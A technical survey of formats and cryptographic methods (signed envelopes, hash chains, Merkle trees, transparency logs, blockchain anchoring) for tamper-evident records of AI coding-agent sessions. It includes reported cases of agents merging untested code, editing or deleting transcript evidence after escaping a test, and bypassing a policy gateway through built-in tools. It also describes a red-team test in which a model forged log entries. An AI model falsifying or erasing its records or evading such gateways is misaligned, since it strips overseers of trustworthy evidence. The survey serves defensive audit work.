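Birkholz and colleagues use the type `user` for input from the person using the agent or from another agent, and in one place for "system input". The `user` message "merge it when the tests pass" could therefore have come from the maintainer, another agent, or the operator's standing instructions. This is a serious gap because the parties disagree about who asked for the merge. A recorder could fill it with an extra field naming the sender, but the draft doesn't define one.

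The model's name is a declared string, so an operator that switches to a cheaper model can still record the advertised one. Messages can also be misattributed by accident when a session uses several models. The `models` field lists them all, but only a message's own `model-id` shows which one wrote it, and that field is optional.

Reasoning entries may contain readable text, encrypted text or nothing, and some agents expose no reasoning. In the sample record, the `content` of the reasoning entry is empty and the `encrypted` field holds text that the model provider encrypted. The maintainer would need the provider's help to read it, and so might the operator. The fifth goal includes finding reasoning that does not match actions, and an auditor can attempt this only if the reasoning is readable. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced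 the agent's actions, so the tool calls and results are better evidence of what the agent did.

### Signing the record

To sign a record, the recorder puts it in an envelope defined by COSE, an IETF standard for signing and encryption. COSE uses CBOR, a binary counterpart to JSON, but the record inside can remain JSON. The envelope has four parts:

| Part | Contents | Covered by the signature? |
|---|---|---|
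| Protected header | Signature algorithm, content type, claims such as the issuer's name | Yes |
| Unprotected header | Session identifier, agent vendor, log format, start and end times, an optional content hash, any receipts from a transparency log | No |
| Payload | The record, or nothing if it is stored elsewhere | Yes, in both cases |
| Signature | The value $s$ | Not applicable |

In simplified form, with the recorder's secret key $sk_R$,

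$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_R,\ \text{protected header} \,\|\, \text{record}).$$

The unprotected header lets people sort envelopes without opening the records. But anyone who handles an envelope can change that header, and the signature will still verify. For example, an operator could move the start time to the day after the double charges. A checker should take the session identifier and times from the record itself and use the header only for sorting.

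The unprotected header also contains the content hash, a SHA-256 hash of the record's bytes. It helps match a record to its envelope or detect a damaged file. Protecting against deliberate changes requires the signature, because someone who edits the record can also replace the hash.

Records can be large or confidential, so the draft allows a detached payload, where the envelope is sent without the record. The signature still covers the record, and a checker needs exactly the same bytes to verify it. The content hash can't replace the record, because the signer signed the record, not the hash. If the operator deletes the record, nobody can verify the maintainer's envelope. Anyone who accepts a detached envelope should also get a copy of the record or have a third party keep one.

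Recorders must sign only after the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints. If a twenty-minute session is signed once, at the end, the operator's software could change a test result in the eighteenth minute, and the signature would cover the changed version. A checkpoint right after the test run would leave much less time to change the result.

### Why the exact bytes matter

Hashes and signatures apply to bytes, and the same record can be written in many ways. These two lines mean the same thing in JSON:

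```json
{"call-id":"c1","is-error":false}
{ "is-error": false, "call-id": "c1" }
```

Two encodings of the same record can differ in their bytes, which gives them completely different hashes. If the recorder signs the first encoding and the operator's database later returns the second, verification fails even though nobody has changed the content. An auditor can't distinguish this from tampering based on the failure alone. The JSON and CBOR versions of a record also have different bytes, so a signature on one does not verify the other.

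Birkholz and colleagues do not prescribe one way of writing a record. This causes a lot of trouble if somebody keeps only a database copy of the record, but none if everyone keeps the bytes that the recorder signed and loads only copies into databases and search tools.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual draft (version 01, 19 August 2026), requires a single form instead. The records in this rival format form a hash chain, with $h_N$ stored in record $N$:

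$$h_N = \text{SHA-256}\big(\mathrm{JCS}(\text{record}_{N-1})\big)$$

The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), published as RFC 8785, removes optional spaces, sorts fields by name, and writes every number and string in one fixed way. Sharif forbids any alternative because two programs that wrote the same records differently would compute different hashes, and one would report a broken chain where the other found none.

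Open-ended fields make this harder. Most maps in the conversation record accept extra fields with any name and content, so that a vendor's own data can survive translation. If a program drops the fields it doesn't recognise, the signature will no longer match its output. Even a program that keeps them may change their values, because JCS treats numbers as double-precision floating-point values, which represent every whole number exactly only up to $2^{53}$. For example, a vendor's message number 9007199254740993 can come out as 9007199254740992. The two numbers then have the same canonical form, so someone could replace one with the other without changing the hash. Applications that use JCS are supposed to write such large numbers as strings, but a vendor may not do this in its logs.

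Extra fields can also contain hostile text. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts preserved in a record may take effect in whatever software processes the record next. An auditor who gives the record to a language model, as Dai and colleagues did to look for faults, should expect that some entries may contain instructions aimed at that model.

### Translating vendors' logs

The common format depends on programs that read a vendor's log and convert it. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) chose the common fields in *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (working copy of the draft from February) by drawing on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor). This is a good basis for coding agents, but all the sessions were attempts to fix security vulnerabilities, so the fields may be less suited to, for example, an agent that books flights.

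Translation can't add information that the original log lacks. Cursor's log, for instance, had no token counts. Other information survives translation, but in fields that general software doesn't read. In a sample entry that Birkholz and Heldt translated from Claude Code, the link to the previous message stays in the vendor's own field, `parentUuid`. A program that rebuilds branches from `parent-id` would miss that link.

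Some values can change meaning in translation. The `status` of a tool result is free text, and the draft's examples include "success", "error" and "completed". A test run with two failures has still completed, so if the translator writes "success" for every run that finished, a careless checker will count that run as a pass.

In version 00 of the draft, Birkholz and colleagues described numeric timestamps as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another. Version 01 uses milliseconds throughout. A program that reads seconds as milliseconds would make the easily noticed error of dating the payments session to January 1970.

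A conversation record keeps tool names and inputs as the vendor wrote them. One agent edits files with a tool called "Edit" and another with "apply_patch", so an auditor who wants to find every file edit still has to know what each vendor calls its editing tools.

It is safest to sign the vendor's log before translating it, so that an auditor who doubts the translation can rerun it on the signed original. The envelope's format field already has values for the native logs of all five agents. The auditor also needs the translating program's name and version, which belong in `recording-agent`, because different versions may translate the same log differently.

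`file-attribution` is the least mature part of the record. It lists the lines of each file that came from a conversation and whether a human, an AI or both wrote them. Birkholz and colleagues say it is "not yet validated against real session data" and that its implementation is still pending. Birkholz and Heldt outline a method that looks for calls to known editing tools and notes which files they changed, but it would miss changes made through the command line. If the coding agent rewrote half of the payments library with one shell command, the method would attribute none of those changes to the agent. For now, the maintainer should rely on the project's version-control history.

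### The vCon extension

A vCon, or virtualized conversation, is a JSON file that records a conversation involving people. An IETF working group is developing the format. *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes an extension that stores an agent's conversation record in a vCon. The agent becomes a party to the conversation, its visible replies become dialogue, its internal trace becomes an attached analysis, and the files it changed become attachments. Software that does not support the extension can ignore it and still read the conversation. The proposal is an individual draft (version 00, 20 May 2026) that expires on 21 November 2026.

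The list of parties would help with the payments dispute. The maintainer, the coding agent and any second agent would each have their own entry, and every visible message would point to the party that sent it. The auditor could then see which party the file lists as the author of "merge it". But McCarthy-Howe acknowledges that whoever made the recording merely asserts the agent's identity. In the draft's example, the recorder is Claude Code, the same software that runs the agent.

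The extension also has places for things the conversation record does not define. One is the legal basis for processing personal data, including what people agreed to. Another is non-file output, such as a database write or the content of a request to an outside service.

The conversation record goes into the vCon as a text string rather than as ordinary JSON fields, so software that reorders the vCon's fields will leave the string's contents unchanged. The original COSE envelope can also be attached, so a checker can verify the recorder's signature separately from the signature on the vCon. McCarthy-Howe also allows a separate analysis entry for each tool call, which makes it easier to remove private material later. But the recorder's signature covers the whole record, so it can't be used to verify the entries individually.

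### The Agent Audit Trail

Sharif's format is a log of actions and decisions. Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, its outcome, and the hash of the previous record. The log doesn't contain the conversation itself, because Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs and requires hashes instead.

In the payments case, the log would show that the agent called the test runner and got a response with a certain hash. The maintainer could not tell from this whether the tests passed. The log might well record the outcome as "success", which means only that the call completed as intended. But if the test runner had kept its own copy of the result, the maintainer could hash that copy and check that the agent had received the same result.

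The main addition is a field called `record_phase`, which shows whether a record was written before, during or after the action. Sharif introduced it because a log could meet the rules of version 00 even if it was written entirely afterwards, so meeting those rules gave no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. Version 01 requires a record before the action whenever the decision is to refuse it or pass it to a human, and provides reason codes for refusals, such as a missing permission. Readers have to check this field to interpret "success", which means that the agent had permission to go ahead if recorded before the action, and that the action worked if recorded afterwards.

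The timing rule is weaker for actions that go ahead. Only systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must log permission before every action that changes something outside the agent. A coding agent probably isn't in that class, so its operator could log the merge only afterwards and still follow the draft.

Sharif recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log when an authority has certified the agent's identity, and argues that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. Whether it has an incentive depends on who runs it. In the draft's example of a £500 transfer, the agent and the gateway that records the transfer both have names under `acme.example`, so they appear to belong to the same company, though the gateway may be independent of the agent.

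| | Conversation record | vCon extension | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool results | In full | In full | Hashes only |
| Reasoning | Text, encrypted text or nothing | The same, inside the attached record | A hash, if anything |
| Who sent a message | `user` or `assistant` | A named party | Not recorded |
| Refused actions | No standard field | No standard field | Yes, with reason codes |
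| Consent to processing | No standard field | Yes | No standard field |
| Branches | Yes, through `parent-id` | Yes, inside the attached record | Not within a session; each parallel path gets its own |
| What is signed | The whole record | The whole vCon | Each record, optionally |

Neither of the two newer formats is ready for strict validators, which would reject the sample record from each. McCarthy-Howe's sample has a field called `session-trace` where Birkholz and colleagues require `session`. Sharif requires session identifiers to be UUIDs, a standard format, but the identifier in the worked example begins with "sess-29mar", which is not valid in a UUID.

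Two individual drafts from spring 2026 propose additional formats. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) defines a signed record for each important action. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a session's log, its signature and a checking script into a single archive.

The maintainer would learn most from combining the audit trail with a conversation record. Sharif allows operators to keep raw data in a separate system, linked to the audit trail by each entry's `record_id`, and a conversation record could serve as that system. The recorder would copy the `record_id` into an extra field on the matching tool call. An auditor could then start from the merge in the audit trail, check whether permission came first, and use the `record_id` to find the test output the agent had received.

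## Detecting changes to a record after it is written

A signature exposes changes made by anyone who lacks the recorder's key. In the payments case, the operator probably has that key, so it could change Tuesday's record on Wednesday, sign it again and delete the original.

Agents may tamper with records too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into an incident in which OpenAI models got out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

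The usual remedy is to send a short fingerprint of the record to somebody else soon after the recorder writes it. If anyone changes the record later, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. Starting from $h_0$ = all zeros, the recorder computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

for each entry $e_i$ and stores the result beside it.

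The sample record of the payments session has eight entries. According to $e_5$, the agent merged revision c71e88, although it had tested a91f03. Suppose the operator changes c71e88 to a91f03 so that the two match. A checker who recomputes the chain gets the stored values up to $h_4$ and a different value for $h_5$, which shows that somebody altered the fifth entry.

But the operator can also recompute $h_5$ to $h_8$ in microseconds, and the new chain is then as valid as the old one. Only someone who kept a copy of the old $h_8$, the head of the chain, can detect the change.

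*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 events from a simulated agent. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It did not expose changes to the last entry, because each entry stored only the hash of the previous one and no later entry held the last one's hash. These results apply to a tamperer who leaves the later hashes alone. When the researchers recorded a second history with its own valid chain, checking the chain alone never exposed it.

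Halo-record is an open-source recorder that uses a hash chain. Zorz (2026) describes it as about 5,300 lines of Python that need no other packages. It adds a line to a file for every tool call, model call, data access or approval, and anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. Zorz points out that an operator could still delete a whole day of records and recompute the rest. To prevent this, a witness outside the operator's control has to periodically store the number of records and the hash at the head of the chain.

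If a witness had stored "8" and $h_8$ at 15:00 on Tuesday, an operator that learned of the double charges on Wednesday would be too late to change the record undetected, but one that noticed the wrong revision at 14:06 would have had almost an hour to do so. Frequent visits by the witness therefore matter most for problems that the operator notices before anybody else does.

Halo-record's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by running a witness service. Kuan told Zorz that adoption was at an early stage, and that most users were engineers and security researchers trying out the software.

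### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the head of a chain, the maintainer needs data on every later entry. This is impractical for a log with a million entries from many customers. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. It hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

$$L_i = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, e_i), \qquad N = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

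The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. In the payments session, $N_{56}$ combines $L_5$ and $L_6$, $N_{5\text{–}8}$ combines $N_{56}$ and $N_{78}$, and the root $R_8$ combines $N_{1\text{–}4}$ and $N_{5\text{–}8}$.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For $e_5$, the proof consists of $L_6$, $N_{78}$ and $N_{1\text{–}4}$. The checker hashes $e_5$ and works upwards:

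$$
\begin{aligned}
L_5 &= H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, e_5) \\
N_{56} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, L_5 \,\|\, L_6) \\
N_{5\text{–}8} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, N_{56} \,\|\, N_{78}) \\
R_8 &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, N_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, N_{5\text{–}8})
\end{aligned}
$$

If the result equals the root the checker already has, $e_5$ is the original entry. The checker never sees the other seven.

The proof contains at most one hash for each level of the tree, or $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes for $n$ entries. For a million entries, that is at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to this maximum.

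A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the maintainer saved the root $R_6$ just after the merge, and the log now has the root $R_8$. The proof consists of $N_{1\text{–}4}$, $N_{56}$ and $N_{78}$, and the checker uses them to compute both roots:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_6 &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, N_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, N_{56}) \\
R_8 &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, N_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, N_{56} \,\|\, N_{78}))
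\end{aligned}
$$

If both roots are right, the first six entries have not changed. An operator that altered $e_5$ between the two roots could not find three hashes that produce both.

The checking software can still be wrong. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (version 01, 12 August 2026), an individual draft on logs for AI agents, reports a bug in the project's own verifier. The verifier repeatedly halved the log's stated size with an operation that handles only 32-bit numbers, so anyone could easily forge both kinds of proof when that size was above $2^{32}$.

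In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built PunkGo, a Merkle log for agents that run on their user's own computer. Agents submit their actions to a central program, the kernel, which checks their permissions and writes the log. Recording an action took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof had 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, matching the formula. The software loads every hash in the log before producing a proof, so this one took 19 milliseconds, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. When Zhang edited an entry directly in the database, its proof failed against the original root.

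PunkGo protects users from their agents, but not outsiders from the user. As Zhang acknowledges, anyone with full control of the computer can stop the kernel, change the database and rebuild the tree. The kernel also records an agent's claims about what it ran without checking them. It can export signed roots, but someone else has to keep them. If the maintainer had run the coding agent locally, a PunkGo log might satisfy the maintainer, but the customers would have less reason to trust it.

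### From signed statement to receipt

A transparency log is a shared log whose keeper issues signed proofs of its contents. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use for TLS. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, generalises the idea to any signed content. The IETF published it as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. The architecture is better known as SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust.

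The payments record would go through it like this:

1. The recorder signs the record in a COSE envelope that names the issuer and the subject, here the operator and its agent. The result is a signed statement. If the record is large or confidential, the statement can contain only its hash.
2. The operator submits the statement to a transparency service.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which might, for example, require a session identifier.
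4. The service adds the statement to its log.
5. The service returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof signed with the service's key.
6. The operator attaches the receipt to the envelope, which makes it a transparent statement.

The maintainer can then check the receipt offline with the service's public key. The IETF defines the receipt format separately, in RFC 9942.

The service must also put its registration policy in the log and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. This makes it hard for the service to secretly relax the rules for one customer. Before adding a statement, the service empties the envelope's unprotected header, so the receipt does not cover the session times stored there.

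A receipt shows that the issuer made the statement and that the service logged it, but the statement may still be false. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that statements may be logged in a different order from the one in which issuers signed them, and that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise rejecting any statement that has no receipt from a trusted service. The maintainer could apply this rule to merges, although a receipt cannot be used to detect an event that nobody recorded.

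Developers have quickly taken up SCITT for agents, but they have not settled on one format. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents. More than a dozen were about AI agents, all of them individual drafts. For example, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) uses a hash chain to order an agent's actions and a transparency service to guard against a second history or missing final entries (version 00, June 2026; version 01 followed in August).

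### Equivocation and witnesses

A dishonest transparency service could show different histories to different people, which is called equivocation. For example, it could keep one log in which the agent merges c71e88 and another in which the agent merges a91f03, then show the first to the maintainer and the second to an auditor.

Both logs can have valid receipts and consistency proofs, so neither the maintainer nor the auditor would notice a problem alone. If they compare what they received, they will find two different roots for the same log size, both signed with the service's key, which is strong evidence against the service.

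People who rely on the same log seldom know each other, so witnesses can do the comparing for them. In the 1F916 Protocol Project's design, a witness follows these steps every five minutes:

1. It fetches the latest signed root and checks the signature.
2. It checks a consistency proof from the last root it saw.
3. It signs the new root.
4. It publishes its signature somewhere the log's keeper cannot write.

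The maintainer chooses a witness in advance and accepts only roots signed by that witness. An honest witness that has signed one history will not sign the other, because no consistency proof connects them. The service would therefore need the witness's help to deceive the maintainer.

Reviewers found several ways around this in the project's software. A witness that sees a log for the first time has no earlier root to compare, so its signature adds almost no assurance. A dishonest service could rename the log to make a witness treat it as new. The draft now forbids verifiers from counting such a signature, and forbids witnesses from checking the service's signature with a key that arrived in the same message.

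The draft requires verifiers to report one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs are valid, and a witness the checker chose has confirmed that the log only grew |
| Consistent, unwitnessed | All proofs are valid under a key the checker already had, but no chosen witness has confirmed the root |
| Unanchored | All proofs are valid, but every key came from the file under test |
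| Diverged | A proof failed, a key did not match, or a witness refused or contradicted the root |

The third verdict is useful because software could easily report such a file as "verified", although anyone can generate a key and sign an invented history with it. The 1F916 Protocol Project runs a log for more than 600 agents, but nobody outside the project has yet built a verifier from the specification alone.

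Using several logs can also expose equivocation. SCITT lets an operator register the same statement with more than one service and attach all the receipts. If one service later replaces the merge record, its earlier receipt contradicts the new history, and another service's receipt confirms the old one. However, an operator could register different versions with different services, and someone would have to compare the logs to notice.

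### Independent custody of agent records

Emirdag's SCITT profile for agent execution (individual draft, version 00, April 2026; version 01 followed on 12 October) places the log with an outside company. In version 00, the operator signs a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract, or a change to an outside system that is hard to undo. The merge would probably count as a material action. The outside company, called the Evidence Custodian, runs the transparency service and must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour.

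Each agent has its own chain. With $t_i$ as the time of the action,

$$c_i = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{SHA-256}(\text{record}_i) \,\|\, c_{i-1} \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, \text{agent ID}\big).$$

The envelope's protected header contains all of these values, so the custodian can check the chain without reading the record. An auditor who has the record checks four things:

1. The record's hash matches the one in the header.
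2. The chain hash is correct.
3. The operator's signature is valid.
4. The sequence number is one higher than the previous record's.

The custodian must reject a record if the operator's software captured it more than five minutes before submission, so on Wednesday the operator could not submit a record with a capture time of 14:05 on Tuesday. But version 00 sets no limit on the time between an action and its capture. A record that gives Tuesday for the merge and Wednesday for the capture could still pass the custodian's timing check. An auditor should treat such a gap as a warning sign.

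The chain also limits speed, because the operator cannot finish a record until it has the hash of the previous one. Hundreds of copies that share an agent ID would have to queue.

Emirdag writes that the signed chain hash gives the same structural guarantee as a Merkle inclusion proof. The chain hash does fix the record's position, but it is much less convenient because a checker needs the header of every later record to connect the merge record to today's head. With a Merkle tree, a few hundred bytes would be enough.

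The draft assumes that the custodian is honest, and acknowledges that a custodian and operator who collude can invent, suppress or change evidence. Independent witnesses would make later changes harder to hide, but they could not tell whether a new record was false.

A custodian may also find it hard to stay independent if the operator pays it, because it has some interest in keeping a paying customer. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) publishes its record format under an open licence, but VERIDIC, the company behind it, keeps its custody infrastructure proprietary. The maintainer should ask who chose the custodian and who can replace it.

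### Anchoring in a blockchain

An operator can also publish its fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Agent Flight Recorder does this, and for each action it records what the model proposed, which policies applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the version of the agent's code, and any agent that delegated the task.

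The recorder chains these events and builds a Merkle tree over every batch, normally 100 events. It then links the batches. With $M_t$ as the Merkle root of batch $t$,

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}).$$

Only the 32-byte $R_t$ and a pointer to the previous one go on the blockchain. If an operator deletes a whole batch, the next batch's pointer has nothing to match.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a transaction. This overhead is negligible next to a typical tool call. Most of the workload was synthetic, but five real coding sessions totaling 38 events showed the same pattern.

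The cost of anchoring depends on the chain and the batch size. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and estimated prices for 100,000 events, assuming one event a second. A layer-2 network is a cheaper chain that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| Events per batch | Time covered by a batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
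| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Events in an unfinished batch have no outside protection yet. The sample payments session has only eight entries, so it would never fill a batch of 100 in a log of its own. Closing the batch when the session ends would be safer. At the same prices, one anchor per session would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum or a quarter of a cent on a layer-2 network.

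In the tampering tests, adding the Merkle tree revealed the edits to the last entry that the chain did not detect. Only the full system revealed the second history, because that history's roots differed from those on the blockchain. The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one staged incident, a text search of the ordinary log for the policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. The researchers chose the incidents and queries themselves, so the improvement on a real incident could be much smaller.

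### Choosing where to anchor

Operators can also use a timestamp service, which receives a hash and returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. This is the simplest option, but it has a serious weakness in a dispute. At 14:06, the operator could get genuine tokens for two versions of the record, one with the hash c71e88 and one with a91f03, and later show whichever suited it. In a transparency log, anyone with access can look for a second version.

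| | Timestamp service | Transparency log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Low | About $0.002 to $7 per anchor |
| Delay | One request and reply | Until the service issues a receipt; witnesses may take minutes longer | Until the batch closes and the chain confirms the transaction |
| Whom the checker trusts | The service, for the time | The log's keeper, or the keeper and witnesses | The blockchain to keep running and not change old entries |
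| Can a checker find a second version? | No | Yes, with access to the log | Yes, if both versions are under an address the checker knows |

The "low" ratings are Bindschaedler and colleagues' own judgement. They did not test a timestamp service or a transparency log against their system.

The paper argues that only a blockchain works when the two sides have not agreed beforehand on whom to trust. This is largely right about the ledger, but the checker still has to know which address belongs to the recorder. The paper suggests that the operator publish the address in a signed document. An operator that prepared two histories under two addresses could wait and publish the address of the more convenient history, so the maintainer should get the address before the work starts. The maintainer also needs the records themselves, because a root on a blockchain is useless if the operator has deleted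 the data it was computed from.

None of the three can establish exactly when an action happened. Brömme explains that an anchor shows only that the data existed by the time of anchoring. Two agents' anchors may also appear in the wrong order, since fees and batching affect how quickly a blockchain accepts them.

A transparency log with an independent witness is probably the best choice for the maintainer and the operator, because they can name the log and the witness in their contract. A blockchain makes more sense for companies whose agents interact without any earlier agreement, as the agents of the traveller, the booking agency and the airline might in Kühlewind and Birkholz's example.

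## Omitted and false entries

Anchoring protects only the entries that the recorder writes. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their blockchain-anchored recorder, and they do not guarantee the truth of anything it writes after an attacker takes over the agent's machine. In the payments case, no attacker is needed, because the operator controls the software that writes the record. The operator can leave out a failed test run, or add an invented one, before the software computes the first hash.

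A valid hash chain shows integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the recorder wrote them. It does not show whether the recorded events happened or whether every event was recorded, which financial auditors have long treated as separate questions.

### Two histories, one log

Zhao's argument about two histories with the same log is a proof with explicit premises:

- The audited party is the agent together with its operator. It keeps its own log, signed or not, and may leave actions out but never invents any.
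- An independent writer, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
- A sound rule answers "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Otherwise it answers "undecidable".

Take the claim that every merge in September followed a passing test of the merged revision. Let $W$ be a possible history of the month and $R(W)$ the records that the auditor's rule $f$ reads. The rule has nothing else to go on, so

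$$R(W_1) = R(W_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(W_1)) = f(R(W_2)).$$

Suppose the claim is true in $W_1$, and $W_2$ is the same history plus one untested merge that the operator leaves out of its log. The log is then identical in both, so a sound rule that uses only the log must return "undecidable", since "supported" would be wrong for $W_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong for $W_1$. The same argument applies to any history in which the claim is true, so no sound rule can return "supported" from the operator's log alone.

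Signatures, hash chains and receipts do not reveal a missing merge, because omitting it changes none of the entries that the operator submits. Zhao proves a similar result for approvals. If only the agent's own software recorded that the maintainer approved a merge, the records could be the same even if nobody had approved it.

The premise that the operator never invents an action favours the operator, and dropping it strengthens the result because more histories then fit the same log. The premise about independent writers matters more, since any finding in the operator's favour depends on it. Zhao also proves only necessary conditions for support, not sufficient ones, so an auditor would still need some assurance that no merge could bypass the independent record.

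The claim is much easier to contradict. Suppose the hosting site's log shows the merge of revision c71e88, and the test runner's log, which is complete for September, contains no pass for c71e88. The claim is then false in every history that fits these records, even if other records are missing. If the runner's log had a gap, the verdict would be "undecidable" again.

### The 28 falsified runs

Zhao cites the experiment by Dai and colleagues in which aider's own hash chain flagged none of 28 falsified records. The researchers wrapped the one function that writes the model's replies to aider's history file. The wrapper either dropped the first reply or added a closing paragraph reporting that every test passed. Aider did 14 coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, once for each kind of falsification.

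Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside aider, with one log of every message to and from the model and another of processes and file changes. They compared the ledger with aider's record to find omissions (text only in the ledger) and inventions (text only in the record). This comparison flagged all 28.

That test was easy because the researchers knew what was false. It also used only one tool, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. In a later, harder test, with 84 runs of three coding tools using GPT-5.5, they fixed the comparison rules before any record existed. The rules detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records.

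The researchers then gave a model the rules and asked it to create false entries that the rules would not catch. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. The researchers had changed one line of the rules after the first round of attempts, and the revised rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

The main limitation for the payments case is that whoever runs the ledger could rewrite both it and the record. The researchers therefore asked the model provider for its own copies of the 708 model calls in those 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For two more tools they tested later, though, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

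The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply without recording it or the rejection. For this and similar reasons, SWE-agent's records omitted 37 of 412 tool calls, across 19 of 28 runs. An omission alone is therefore not evidence of dishonesty.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. Human readers caught 37% of altered records by majority vote, with three readers per record. Dropped replies were the hardest alteration to spot. Claude labeled 7 of the 14 records with a dropped reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

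### Where the recorder sits

| Position | Omissions from the agent's record that it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent software | None, because it writes that record | Whatever the software drops or misreports |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Any call that passes through it | Calls made by another route |
| Operating system | Commands, processes and file changes on that machine | What a remote service did with a request |
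| Receiving service | Any request that reached the service | Local actions, and calls to other services |

A recorder inside the agent software has access to prompts, retries, abandoned branches and any exposed reasoning, while recorders elsewhere have access to only part of this. That makes it the right choice for debugging logs, but an outsider cannot use it to check the software itself.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against a policy and logs the decision. In tests with two agent systems, Kodathala left the agents' built-in shell, file and web tools enabled. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway, so the gateway's log was accurate but did not contain the action.

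Kodathala therefore recommends disabling the overlapping tools and keeping passwords and keys at the gateway, which uses them only for calls it has approved. If the gateway has the only key to the hosting site, the coding agent cannot merge without leaving an entry at the gateway. The maintainer would still want someone other than the operator to run the gateway.

**Operating system.** *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes agents with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. It uses eBPF to intercept the agent's TLS traffic and watch its system calls, the requests through which a program opens files or starts other programs. A recorder at this level would capture the coding agent running `make test` or deleting a test file, even if the agent's own log omitted it.

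Dai and colleagues tested one kind of false entry that can be detected from this position but not from a log of model traffic. Their software changed a failing test's output to a pass before the model or the record received it, so the false result also appeared in the model's traffic. But the process log contained the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. It does not identify which test failed.

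Whoever administers the machine can switch off such a recorder. In the payments case, the operator administers the machine, so the maintainer would want attestation that an approved recorder was running in a TEE.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call write the record. The service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The receipt contains the action type, the result status, and hashes of the input and output. An operator cannot forge or edit a receipt without the service's key.

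This is the strongest position for the payments case, because the test runner and the hosting site handled the two disputed events. It is useless for anything the agent did on its own machine. If the agent ran the tests locally with a shell command, the test runner would have nothing to sign.

### Numbering and comparing entries

A recorder can lose entries by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and writes each decision to a hash chain. When the database confirmed writes before they reached the disk, crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still verified, because the missing entries were the newest ones.

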